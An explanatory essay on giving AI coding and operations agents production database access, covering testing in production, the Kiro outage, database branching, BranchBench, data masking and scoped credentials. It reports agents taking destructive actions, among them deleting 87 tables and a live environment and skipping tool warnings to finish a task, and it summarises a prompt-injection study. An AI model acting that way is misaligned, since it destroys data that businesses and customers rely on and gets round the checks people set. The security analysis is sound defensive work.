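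A fault that goes unnoticed for days is harder to undo. Suppose the agent's new code goes live on Monday and saves some delivery addresses incorrectly, and nobody notices until Thursday. Restoring Monday's database would bring back the old addresses but also erase three days of orders, so the team would probably have to repair the records one by one. Restoring the database also wouldn't refund card payments or bring back parcels that had already shipped.

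## The case for letting agents work in production, and how they come to be let in

Faults get past both staging and review, so some engineers conclude that a team should stop trying to catch every fault before release and get better at working in production. They first argued this about human programmers, and the case for giving agents production access rests on much of the same reasoning.

### Testing in production

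Charity Majors, co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, made the case for testing in production in *I test in prod* (Increment, 2019). Tests before release can look for failures that someone has already seen or can predict. Production adds conditions that nobody can fully copy, such as unreliable networks, many simultaneous connections, outside software with its own retry rules, and the time of day. Each release is also a unique combination of code, settings, machines and time. Majors therefore regards every release as a test, and thinks teams test badly in production because they won't admit they are doing it.

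Her main example is Honeycomb's upgrade of the operating system on its production servers in May 2019. The engineers tested the upgrade, wrote a script for it, and tried it first in staging and on servers for the company's own use, but it still went wrong in production. New storage servers start by copying data from existing ones, and this clashed with jobs scheduled to run on the hour. The team had tested the start-up only during 50 of the 60 minutes in an hour. A team that starts its tests at random minutes needs 17 of them for a 95% chance that at least one falls in the other ten. That is few enough that a better test could have caught this fault, but only if someone had suspected that the minute mattered.

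Majors offers a rule of thumb, without data, that 20% of the effort catches 80% of the bugs and that returns fall steeply after that. She would put the remaining effort into releasing small changes often, recording what each one does to real requests, and recovering quickly. The team also sets an error budget, which is the amount of failure it has decided users can tolerate. If the shop promises that its site will work 99.9% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

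A single fault can use up all of that. Flagsmith's *Why You Should Be Testing in Production and The Best Practices* describes a 44-minute outage at the company in 2021. Flagsmith had tested the code in a staging environment with the same software as production, and every check had passed, but the live data differed from the data in staging. The company sells feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off without a new release, so it has a commercial interest in recommending testing in production. The outage is good evidence that staging misses faults, but it is equally good evidence for putting better data in staging.

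Gradual release limits the damage from problems that testing misses. A team sends the new version to a small share of users, watches for errors, and widens the release if none appear. Gud (2019), an engineer at Uber, said in the talk *Testing in Production at Scale* that testing in production was once frowned upon but is increasingly viable for software built from many small services. The Next Web (2022) gives Facebook as the usual model, with changes going first to about 1% of users in one country, but objects that few companies have as many users as Facebook.

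The arithmetic supports that objection. Suppose a fault affects one order in 10,000, and a new version handles 1% of orders on its first day. A service with 100 million orders a day would see about 100 failures that day. A shop with 5,000 orders a day would send 50 through the new version and have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one failure.

### Companies without staging

Some small companies have dropped staging. Changelog's *Why we don't use a staging environment* relays the reasoning of the team at Squeaky, which runs its code only on laptops and in production and releases every change as soon as someone merges it into the main code. The team believes this helps it ship faster and has led to fewer faults in production.

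In *How We Ship Every Day* (2026), Blue reports that it sent 946 commits to production in 30 days, with three engineers and more than 19,000 companies as customers. Blue argues that staging drifts from production and delays every change, so it relies instead on strict automatic code checks and hundreds of test files, including 150 that run against a real database rather than a mock. A new version receives traffic only after passing a health check, and one command restores the old version. Blue has used that command a handful of times in the past year.

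This is weaker support for giving agents production access than it first appears. Blue tests in production by releasing code quickly and watching what happens, but it still uses isolated environments, since its tests run against a separate database. Every change to its infrastructure goes through files in the code repository, so nobody logs in to a server to edit its settings. An agent could write much of Blue's code without the password to the live database.

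Blue also sets conditions for its method that an agent may not meet. The company says the team must be small, and everyone on it must trust every engineer to reason about consequences. A team without that trust, it says, needs a review step or a staging environment. Most changes must also be easy to reverse. When a change deletes data, affects billing or moves money, Blue reviews it more closely, releases it in phases and schedules it for a quiet time.

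Majors wants more direct contact than this. She complains that companies bar people from production when they should be building guardrails there. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, she says that copies of production teach engineers to take dangerous shortcuts and "run terrifying commands". After the July 2025 deletion, Replit's agent named a command that fits this description and is routine in development. But part of her argument is about how people learn. An engineer who works in production every day develops a feel for it. A language model doesn't normally change as it works, so an agent keeps only the experience that its harness saves as notes.

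### Work that needs live evidence

The case for giving agents production access is stronger when their job is to diagnose production failures. If an online shop's payments start failing, the evidence is in the last few minutes of production logs, and staging may be working perfectly. Slow queries and faults that affect only one customer can also depend on data in the live database. An agent could try to recreate these problems in staging, but it would need to know the cause first.

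Cloud providers sell operations agents on this premise. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers one called Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. According to AWS, the agent starts investigating when an alarm goes off, combines monitoring data with the code and recent release history, and maps how the application's parts depend on each other. AWS also suggests scheduling a daily check for slow queries.

The published evidence for these products comes mostly from their sellers. When AWS put the agent on general sale, it reported that trial customers had cut the time to resolve incidents by up to 75% and that the agent identified the root cause with 94% accuracy. At Western Governors University, an investigation took 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The cause was in one function's configuration, and the relevant knowledge was recorded only in an internal document that nobody had found.

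In another of the success stories, the restaurant software company Zenchef used the agent during a hackathon to trace a fault in 20 to 30 minutes. AWS's launch announcement attributes the fault to wrongly set permissions on a server, but its later product page attributes it to new code that couldn't handle an unexpected value in the database. The discrepancy matters because the product's selling point is finding the right cause. The speed figures also compare an agent that has live access with people who also have it, so they don't measure how much worse the agent would do with only a copy of the production system.

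Microsoft argues for letting agents act on production systems as well as read from them. Its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live systems running) can restart services and change settings because, Microsoft says, "diagnosis without action wastes time". The company describes an investigation that takes five minutes and a manual fix that takes another ten. In its worked example, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. because a server's memory is 94% full. The agent finds that a restart solved a similar problem before and proposes another. An engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%, although the restart has not fixed whatever filled the memory both times.

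Both companies limit what their agents can do at first. Microsoft's agent has read-only access until the customer grants it more, and it refuses to run delete commands. AWS's *What's new* records that AWS let customers ask its agent to act on their accounts on 25 August 2026, but actions that create or modify anything are off by default. Read-only access is a compromise between exclusion and full access, and it is enough for much of the diagnostic work.

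Customers can then widen the access as their confidence grows. Microsoft advises them to start in a mode where a person approves each action and move to autonomous operation once they trust the pattern, though it recommends the approval mode for production systems. Justifying that trust takes a long record. If an engineer has approved 30 actions and all went well, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 actions without a failure.

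### How a borrowed key becomes permanent

An agent can also end up with lasting production access that nobody decided to give it. Suppose the shop's agent has failed three times to reproduce the missing receipts in staging, and customers are complaining. A developer pastes the production connection string into `.env`, a file that programs on her laptop read for their settings. Within a minute, the agent finds the accounts with two email addresses. Considered alone, her decision was reasonable, since the benefit was immediate and the job was short.

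In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the database toolmaker Prisma, Madden (2026) calls giving an agent production credentials bad practice but says "lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects, because it is convenient.

Once the receipts are fixed, nothing prompts the developer to revoke the key. Revoking it would take a minute, but leaving it active causes no visible problem, and she may need it again next week. If the shop's developers forget to revoke one lent key in ten, then after 20 loans there is an 88% chance that at least one key still works.

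Then other work comes to rely on the key. The agent's next task succeeds on the first attempt because it can look at real orders. A colleague schedules a nightly report that uses the same connection, and someone adds a line to the agent's instruction file telling it to check the live database first. Revoking the key would now break things, and no one person knows all of them. A network administrator quoted in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) described a major outage that happened when a credential used by an agent expired. Nobody knew about it until systems failed. An engineer who has been through such an outage will hesitate to revoke another key whose purpose is unclear.

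An agent that keeps the key after the job is done poses far more risk than the developer considered. If one command in 100,000 does harm, a job of 50 commands has a 0.05% chance of causing damage. Over a year of running 20 commands in production every working day, the chance is about 5%, a hundred times the risk of the original job.

Madden describes an agent that picked up such a key during an unrelated task. Someone asked it to change one field in a database schema, but the project's `.env` file pointed at production, and the agent deleted 87 tables. Madden notes that database tools' warnings often include the option for skipping them, and that an agent trying to finish its task will use it. He doesn't explain how the production address got into the file.

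Software can make an agent's borrowed access expire. When Microsoft's agent lacks permission for an operation, an administrator can authorise it with their own credentials. Microsoft says the agent does not keep those permissions and returns to its own identity afterwards. The developer at the shop had only a text file, with no mechanism to make the access expire.

### How many agents keep their access

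The best figures on persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task ends, come from the survey that Atwell reports. 1Password, which sells password and access management tools, commissioned it from KW Research. It covered 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff, who answered online between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. Of the developers, 40% said they give agents persistent access to systems or credentials.

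The 40% could overstate or understate the share of developers whose agents hold a forgotten production key. It doesn't separate production from other systems, so an agent with a permanent password to a test database would count. It also includes deliberate lasting access, such as that of an agent that runs every night. But people can't report keys they have forgotten. The figure also leaves out small firms, and Madden thinks the habit is most common on small projects.

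Other answers suggest that many of these agents reach real data. Among all respondents, 71% said that agents at their company could access sensitive data such as customer information, and agents were accessing data without approval at 41% of the organisations. 1Password also reports that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access. Okta, which also sells access management, found something similar outside engineering. Its *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 16% of employees share login credentials with AI tools, a category that includes chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents.

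The survey also helps explain why developers do this. While 65% of them said their employer expects or encourages them to use agents, only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. Among all respondents, 47% wanted credentials that expire after each task before they would confidently expand their use of agents. This is 1Password's own product area, but such credentials would also have stopped the shop's loan from becoming permanent.

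### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Majors's argument depends on guardrails that work in production, and a December 2025 outage at AWS shows what can happen when they don't. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that a service customers use went down. Amazon publicly disputed the report the next day.

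The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises the newspaper's account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes that account to four unnamed people. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds the detail about permissions. Amazon's side comes from Amazon itself and from a statement quoted by The Stack.

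| | The Financial Times's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A "brief" interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's misconfigured role (a set of permissions) was broader than expected |
| Supervision | The agent had an operator's permissions, and nobody had to review its changes | The same problem could occur with any tool or with manual work |
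| Number of outages | At least two involving AI tools | One; the claim that a second affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its public reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it does not say how long the interruption lasted. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times had reported Amazon acknowledging a second incident. Amazon denies only a second event that "impacted AWS", so both statements could be true.

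Amazon blamed the agent's permissions, while the newspaper's sources blamed the decision to let it work unsupervised. These explanations concern different parts of the same risk. For an agent to cause this kind of outage, its permissions must be too broad, and it must then choose a destructive fix. If its permissions are too broad in one task out of 50, and it chooses a destructive fix in one out of 200 of those tasks, it will cause an outage about once in 10,000 tasks. Halving either rate halves the risk.

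If the sources are right, for any job that requires permission to delete things, the team needs correct settings and either a person to approve drastic steps or an agent that reliably avoids them. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention.

If Amazon is right, agents can work in production as long as their permissions are correct, and Kiro was no more to blame than a script would have been. This view fits the principle that credentials determine what an agent can affect. But Amazon claims only that any tool could have caused the outage, not that every tool was equally likely to. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Neither side published figures that would settle the question, and Amazon has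 a commercial interest in defending Kiro.

Amazon's version is also a problem for people who want agents in production, because AWS sells the system that many companies use to set permissions, and one of its own engineers was working with a role that was too broad. Companies with less expertise probably make this mistake at least as often. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. If the rule does cover them, an agent that could start work on a fault within seconds may have to wait for a colleague to approve its access.

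## The case for giving agents better copies of production

An agent working on a copy seldom has to wait for a colleague's approval, because its mistakes there rarely affect customers. People who favour better copies think that agents need production mainly because existing copies are poor, and that these are poor mainly because good ones have been slow and expensive to make. A full copy of a terabyte database takes hours to load and uses as much disk space as the original, so a team typically keeps one, shares it and lets it go out of date. If a complete and current copy took seconds to make and cost a few cents, every agent could have its own.

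### Copy-on-write branching

A database branch comes close to this. It is a writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only its own changes. The technique is called copy-on-write, because the system copies a piece of data only when someone writes to it. The database company Xata explains it in Xata's *Instant Postgres branching* with a small database of eight blocks, which are fixed-size pieces of storage:

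1. An index records where each block is on disk. The original database, called the parent, finds its data through this index.
2. Creating a branch copies the index but none of the blocks, so the parent and the branch read the same eight blocks.
3. When the branch changes a record in block 3, the system copies that block, changes the copy and points the branch's index to it. The parent's index still points to the old block. A write to the parent works the same way and leaves the branch with the old version.

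Deleting the branch discards its index and any blocks that only it uses, which leaves the parent unchanged. If an online shop's agent empties the orders table on a branch, the team can delete the branch and make another.

Xata says creating a database branch takes about three seconds, however large the parent database is. According to Xata's *What is database branching?*, a branch that modifies 5% of the data needs about 5% more space, because storage grows only with the changes. Neon's *Which Managed Postgres services support giving each engineer a full copy* gives a storage price of $0.35 per gigabyte a month. At that price, storing ten full copies of a 50-gigabyte database would cost $175 a month, while ten branches that each change 5% of it would cost $8.75. A running branch also needs a server. Xata lists one with four processors at $0.19 an hour, so a 20-minute task would add about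 six cents.

Branches also reduce stale data. If a customer record changes on average once every 30 days, the chance that a given record is out of date is about 0.02% in a ten-minute-old branch, compared with 21% in a week-old snapshot. A branch can also start from a past moment, if the provider still has the history. The shop's team could branch from just before a receipt went missing and let the agent process that order again.

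A branch's data becomes outdated after the branch is created. Databricks, the data company that owns Neon, advises users in its documentation to reset a branch to its parent when they need newer data, but a reset discards the branch's own changes. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database whose "rebase" command moves a branch onto newer data and keeps its changes. The database is an early preview that runs inside a web browser.

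### Neon, Xata and Dolt

Xata, Neon and Dolt all share unchanged data between branches, but they do it in different parts of the database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs.

Xata copies blocks in the storage system underneath PostgreSQL, so PostgreSQL runs unmodified. But storage blocks don't line up with the database's records, so correcting one letter in an address can copy a whole block, which is 4 to 64 kilobytes in systems of this type.

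Neon uses the write-ahead log, where PostgreSQL records every change before applying it. Separate servers receive this log and can reconstruct any page (a fixed-size piece of a table) as it was at any point in the log. A branch starts at one of these points and keeps its own log from there. The first read of a page may be slow because the server has to replay log entries to rebuild it.

Dolt stores the database as a tree and labels each piece with a hash, a short code computed from the piece's contents. A branch is a named pointer to the root of a tree. DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* (2024) explains that when someone changes a value, Dolt copies the piece that holds it, computes a new hash, and updates each piece above it, up to the root. When comparing two branches, Dolt can skip any part of the tree whose hash is the same in both.

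| | Xata | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new branch consists of | A copy of the block index | A marked point in the log | A pointer to a tree's root |
| A write stores | A new copy of the block | New log entries and pages | The changed piece and those above it |
| Each branch runs on | Its own server | Its own server | One server shared by all branches |
| Merging into the parent | A separate tool, for schema changes | Not supported | Built in |

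Merging matters because production keeps changing while the agent works. If the shop replaced its database with the agent's branch an hour later, it would lose an hour of orders. In *Postgres with data branching and PII anonymization*, Tudor Golubenco of Xata concedes that creating a branch solves only half of the problem of changing a schema. With most systems, the useful result of the agent's work is therefore a migration script, which the team reviews and runs on production in the usual way. Dolt can also merge the data, by comparing both versions with their common ancestor, but someone has to decide what happens when the same record has changed in both.

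### How agents use branches

Agents seem to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, September 2025) reported that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. If both figures compare the same groups, agents performed about 2.5 times as many rollbacks per branch.

The paper gives these figures in a single sentence and doesn't state the period they cover, the number of users or the method. If they are totals rather than averages per user, they partly reflect how many agents use Neon. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of the paper's authors, co-founded Databricks, which gives them good access to Neon's data but also an interest in the conclusion.

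Liu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though. Agents start with little knowledge of a database and make up for it by trying many things and abandoning most of them. When the researchers gave two small language models more attempts at database questions, success rates rose by between 14% and 70%. Those models are now old, and stronger ones may need fewer attempts.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), reports that agents now create 80% of new databases on Neon, up from 0.1%, and 97% of testing and development environments. Copies are unusually cheap on Neon, so these figures probably overstate how common it is for agents to work on copies elsewhere. But they show that agents will work on copies in large numbers when copies are easy to get. An agent that often rolls back its changes would be dangerous on a live database, where some of its abandoned attempts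 would already have affected customers.

### BranchBench

In April 2026 Ang, Durand and colleagues published BranchBench to test whether existing databases could support this kind of work. In the benchmark, scripts standing in for agents repeatedly create a branch, change it, run queries to judge the result, and sometimes delete the branch. The researchers tested Neon, Xata, Dolt and TigerData, along with two methods built into PostgreSQL: cloning the database's files, and using transactions, which are groups of changes that the database can undo together.

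No system finished all five workloads within the limit of two hours for each. Neon and Dolt came closest to supporting the full range:

| Workload | What the agent does | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Changes the schema and data, then runs tests | 25 of 100 steps | Finished |
| Failure reproduction | Replays logged transactions to find the one that caused an error | Finished | Finished |
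| Data cleaning | Compares ways to correct faulty records | 26 of 200 steps | Finished |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Explores a tree of plans, such as which warehouse ships each order | 33 of 1,000 steps | 170 of 1,000 steps |
| Simulation | Runs 1,000 random trials, such as a month of orders | 348 of 1,000 steps | Did not finish |

Neither Neon nor Dolt was fast at both branching and reading. Neon starts a separate server for each branch, so it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Its cloud service also allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

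Some of that gap may have come from a fault in Dolt's query planner that DoltHub, the company behind Dolt, could fix. According to DoltHub's *Branch bench performance update* (2026), the planner had not been using the right index for a type of benchmark query that compares three columns at once, such as warehouse, district and order number. DoltHub changed the planner in June and ran the benchmark again.

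The results for Xata are even less conclusive. The researchers found that it created branches far more slowly than Neon or Dolt, but it completed no workload because Xata's staff disabled the researchers' access during the tests. Xata has since announced a new storage system.

*Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), a summary by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that built the benchmark, says agents need dozens, hundreds or thousands of live branches. That is true of an agent that searches through a thousand possible plans, but the shop's team needs one branch per task. With ten agents at work, it would have about ten live branches, half of Neon's limit in the tests. If a branch takes five seconds to create and the task takes ten minutes, the wait adds less than 1% to the total time.

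BranchBench supports this reading. In a separate test that used one branch at a time, reads on that branch didn't slow down on either Neon or Dolt as the number of other branches increased. In the software development workload, five agents made new branches as they worked, and Neon reached its limit. If each agent had kept to one branch, there would have been only five branches.

Using one branch per task makes it harder to undo a single step. In the researchers' example, an agent adds a loyalty tier to each customer's record, finds that almost everyone is in the lowest tier, and wants to keep the new column but redo the calculation. The agent uses three branches to do this, which any of the branching products could support.

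The failure reproduction workload is the most useful for the shop. Suppose one of 1,000 logged transactions corrupted an order. The agent branches from a point before the damage, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the order. If the order is already wrong, the agent starts again with the first 250. Otherwise, it tries the first 750. Ten rounds are enough to find the transaction that corrupted it. Every system except Xata finished this workload. Someone must give the agent the log and an earlier copy of the data, but the agent never has to connect to the live database.

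### Preview environments

An application needs more than a database, so teams also build preview environments, which are temporary running copies of the application, each for one proposed change. When a developer or agent opens a pull request, Xata's software creates a database branch for the tests and the preview to use, then deletes it once someone merges or closes the request. Neon offers something similar through the hosting company Vercel. Each environment lasts only as long as its pull request, so it has little time to drift from production. Agents working on different pull requests also can't overwrite each other's test data, because they use separate branches.

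A preview environment can still have poor data. Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* notes that the branches its competitor Supabase creates from pull requests start without production data. They run the project's migrations and load the team's seed file. Such a branch keeps the agent away from other people's work, but it wouldn't have reproduced the shop's bug, in which old accounts with two email addresses in one field didn't get their receipts.

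Neon has been extending branches to other parts of an application. In December 2025, Neon's *Branchable Auth, 80 Free plan projects, and purely usage-based billing* (2025) announced that user accounts and login sessions would branch with the database, and Neon has since added stored files in beta. Neon can do this because it runs those services itself. To benefit, the shop would have to move its logins and product photographs to Neon, which would make it more dependent on one supplier.

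The agent's session can also stop matching a branch. In their paper on agentic data environments, Ang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a database's structure into a Python program and then tries a different structure. If the system rolls back only the database, the program still holds the old description. They are building a tool that saves the whole working state together. In preliminary tests, it saved one gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool.

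Preview environments improve separation only if the agent's credentials are limited to the copy. Anthropic's *Neon* describes a connector that lets Claude apply a migration to a temporary branch before committing it. Users choose read-only or full access when they connect it. With full access, Claude can manage the project, not just the temporary branch, so the branch protects production only as long as Claude uses it. A stricter team would have another program create the branch and give the agent only that branch's connection string. The team should also check that the branch's password doesn't work on production, since a copied database may include copied accounts.

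### Test modes and recorded traffic

A branch can't include the payment provider or the email service, because other companies run them. Ang and colleagues say the providers of such services would have to offer versions that an agent can branch, or the team would have to approximate the services by replaying recorded behaviour or modelling it.

A payment provider's test mode can stand in for the live service, but it has no record of the shop's live payments. A branch of the production database contains references to those payments, so if the agent tries to refund a real order on the branch, the provider will reject the request even if the refund code is correct. The agent has to place a new order in test mode and refund that one instead, so it can't reproduce a fault that depends on an old payment.

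The alternative is to record the real requests that customers send to the shop, along with the responses from outside services, and replay both in a copy of the shop's system. This would expose an agent's new checkout code to the unusual addresses and very large baskets that people don't think to include in test data. If the replay preserves the original timing, it may also reproduce faults that occur when two orders arrive milliseconds apart, though small delays in the copy could hide them.

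A recording becomes less useful as the code changes. If the agent's new code sends the payment provider a request that the old code never sent, such as a check for whether a card has expired, the recording contains no response to it. The recording also can't show how customers would react to the new version. When a checkout becomes slow, people press the button twice, but the recording contains only their clicks on the old version.

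### Emails, payments and live load

If the agent's code reaches a live service from a branch, it has the same effect as it would from production. Rolling back the branch doesn't recall an email or return a customer's money.

More realistic data makes this mistake worse. With a live email key, an application using a staging database of invented customers would mostly send messages to addresses that don't exist, but on a branch of production it would send them to real people. If the shop keeps a list of receipts waiting to go out, the branch starts with a copy of that list, and a preview environment with a live key could send every receipt a second time. The team therefore has to block outgoing messages and payments before it starts the application on a branch.

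A branch also lacks the customer load of a live system. Neon's *Branching* presents the reverse as an advantage, since creating a branch puts no load on the parent. A branch of the shop's database has all 50 million rows, so the agent can catch a query that is slow because the table is large, but it won't see how that query runs while 200 customers are using the same server. The first reads on a new Neon branch may also be slower than the same reads in production, so the agent's timings can be too high as well as too low.

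### Personal data and masking

A branch of production contains every customer's name and address, and Golubenco points out that this is by design and often breaks compliance rules. Because branches are easy to create, the data also ends up accessible in more places. A team that opens 40 pull requests a week could have 40 sets of customer records, each with its own connection string. If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, it may remain in earlier branches. Neon lets users set a branch to expire after an hour, a day or a week, which limits how long these copies last.

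Agents also expose any customer record they read to the company that runs the language model, because an agent's harness adds the result of each query to the prompt. This doesn't happen if the team runs the model itself.

Masking reduces this exposure, and it works best before anyone creates a branch. Xata's *PostgreSQL Branching* describes a pipeline that masks production data while copying it into a staging replica, then makes every branch from that replica, so developers and agents never receive an unmasked branch. The pipeline also copies schema changes, which PostgreSQL's built-in logical replication omits.

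Masking the replica before branching also saves storage. If the team masked each branch separately, it would rewrite every customer record in every branch, and copy-on-write would store a new copy of each rewritten block. For a 20-gigabyte customer table and ten branches, that could add 200 gigabytes. Branches created from a masked replica share the same masked blocks.

Masking makes a copy less faithful to production. A script that puts one random address in every email field removes the double addresses that caused the shop's missing receipts, so even a complete and current copy no longer has the fault.

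A more careful script could replace letters with other letters and digits with other digits but leave the punctuation alone. A field that held two email addresses would then keep both @ signs, even if nobody knew such fields existed. The script would still hide other faults. Some badly written programs mistake the surname Null for an empty field, and a script that turns "Null" into "Kefd" removes the only record that could reveal the problem.

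Every detail that a script preserves can also help someone identify a customer. If the masked copy keeps the exact time and price of each order, the team can investigate faults in discounts and delivery slots. But a shop with 5,000 orders a day receives only three or four a minute on average, so someone who knows when a neighbour ordered and what she paid could probably find her record and see everything else she has bought.

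The team can check for some of the damage. A scheduled job could reduce each email field to its shape, with "a" for every letter and "9" for every digit, and count the shapes in production and in the masked copy. Only the counts would leave production. If 50 fields in production have two @ signs and none in the copy do, the team knows the script has removed an irregularity and can correct the script. This check can't detect the customer called Null, because "Null" and "Kefd" have the same shape. Someone has to look at the real record to find that fault.

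## The case for limited production access

To find that fault, a team could let an agent read the real record but not change it. A full production password lets an agent both see and change the live system, and supporters of limited access want to separate those permissions. The shop's agent had to see the customer table to find the accounts with two email addresses, but it never had to delete an order. A team can give the agent a read-only account or a credential that expires after one task, or have it propose changes that another service tests and applies.

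### Read-only access

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases together with logins and file storage, released a detailed version of the first arrangement on 20 October 2026. Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Operate with confidence*, explain how a customer's own coding agent can check a live project on a schedule. The agent connects through MCP, and the customer adds two restrictions to the connection's web address. One confines the agent to a single project. The other, `read_only=true`, makes every query run as a database user who can't write. Supabase supplies a prompt for each of four checks:

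| Check | What the agent looks for | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Server errors and a shortage of free database connections | Hourly |
| Security | Failed logins and permission checks, and findings from Supabase's own security scan | Daily |
| Performance | Slow queries, and queries waiting for others to finish | Hourly |
| Resources | Growth in requests, errors, storage, tables and connections | Daily |

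On each run, the agent fetches the current thresholds from Supabase's documentation, queries the logs and the database, and compares the results with the thresholds. It might report that server errors passed 1% and doubled from the previous hour, and name the log to read next. If it finds nothing wrong, it reports nothing. The hourly prompt, published in full in Supabase's *Health*, instructs the agent to record any check that fails to run as "unable to assess" and not to attempt repairs.

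In read-only mode, the database rejects any attempt to change data, so the protection doesn't depend on the model obeying a prompt. The mode also switches off the tools that pause projects, release new functions and merge branches, according to Supabase's instructions on GitHub. A scheduled agent can't stop to ask for approval, so Eubank and colleagues advise approving in advance only the read-only tools that its prompt requires.

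These checks suit sudden failures. They would probably have missed the shop's lost receipts, since four failures in 35,000 weekly orders is about 0.01%, far below a 1% threshold. But once customers complained, a programmer could have had the agent search the live customer table over the same connection, though a person would still have had to make the repair.

### How Supabase's advice changed

Thirteen months before this release, Supabase advised on its blog, "Never connect AI agents directly to production data" (bilharmer, 2025, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*). In an earlier setup guide, the company described the connection as suitable only for development and testing, and recommended read-only mode to anyone who had to use real data. In its newer guide, Supabase permits a production connection "only when the task requires production evidence". The user should then choose one project,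 read-only mode, as few tools as possible and the narrowest query that can answer the question.

The earlier post helps explain why a flat ban was hard to sustain. bilharmer observed that many people who build apps with agents have no staging environment and develop directly on the production database. Telling them never to connect doesn't help them connect more safely.

Supabase has since tightened its settings, but it hasn't published evidence that agents have become harder to trick, and the newer guide contains the same example attack as the old one. Supabase therefore seems to have made the change because it judged live evidence to be worth some risk. It also has a commercial interest in that judgement, because its hosting is worth more to customers whose agents can help run their projects.

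### Credentials that expire

A read-only account can last for years and cover far more data than any one task needs. Cockroach Labs' *Why Your AI Agent Has an Identity Problem* (2026) describes a customer support agent that ran for three months under an account with read access to a company's entire customer database. Someone had given the account that access during development, for convenience. A security review found the account, but the logs recorded only what the account had done, so the team couldn't tell which records the agent had read or why. Cockroach Labs sells a database with access controls and doesn't name the company, so the story is hard to check.

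Its recommended alternative is a credential for one task, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent proves its identity to a token service, using a first credential that opens no data.
2. It requests the access that the task needs, such as reading two tables.
3. The service checks the request against the team's policy and issues a credential for those tables that expires after, say, 20 minutes.
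4. The harness holds the credential and attaches it to the agent's queries, so the model never sees it.

The first step solves what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the bootstrap paradox, in which an agent needs a credential before it can ask for one. The last step matters because a model with a password in its prompt can repeat that password in a log or a reply.

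If the shop's developers issued 100 of these credentials a year, the agent would have production access for about 33 hours, or 0.4% of the year. Nobody would have to remember to revoke them. Unlike a read-only account, such a credential can also permit a narrow change, such as correcting one customer's email field.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measures how much harm narrowly scoped credentials prevent. In each of 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail or payments, a small language model began an ordinary task and then read text with a hostile instruction planted in it, such as one to delete a file it had been asked to summarise. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted that same request under four kinds of credential. One allowed every action, and the other three allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed.

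The service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on which of five models made it, and in none with the narrow credentials. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, of which 405 failed even with the broad credential, so the narrow scope prevented the other 1,649. It blocked no legitimate requests. The models were just as easy to fool under every credential, because the experiment changed only what happened after they chose which request to make.

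The zero result is weaker evidence than it looks because Hagverdiyev wrote each scope by hand, knowing the task, and every planted attack asked for something outside it. The experiment shows that a correct limit works, but doesn't test whether a busy team would set one. An attack can also stay inside the scope. If the shop's agent is allowed to refund one particular order, the customer can still persuade it to issue a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

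Setting the limit is difficult because an agent's needs change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of GitHub token would give it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would fit this task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

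Investigations are especially hard to scope in advance. The shop's agent would probably request the email log first and realize only later that it needs the customer table. If a person has to approve every request for more access, people may start approving without looking. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, although many of those requests may have been reasonable. Approval is also hard to automate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no widely adopted way to express a purpose such as "find out why receipts are missing" in terms that a database can enforce.

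### Changes that another service applies

In the third arrangement, the agent can change production without connecting to its database. Prisma announced such a service, the Migration Runner, in July 2026 for the databases it hosts. As Madden describes it, the agent holds a token for Prisma's service instead of the database's connection string. The agent writes a migration and asks the service to test or run it. For a test, the service duplicates the production database, applies the migration to the duplicate and reports what happened. For a real run, it backs up the production database before applying the migration.

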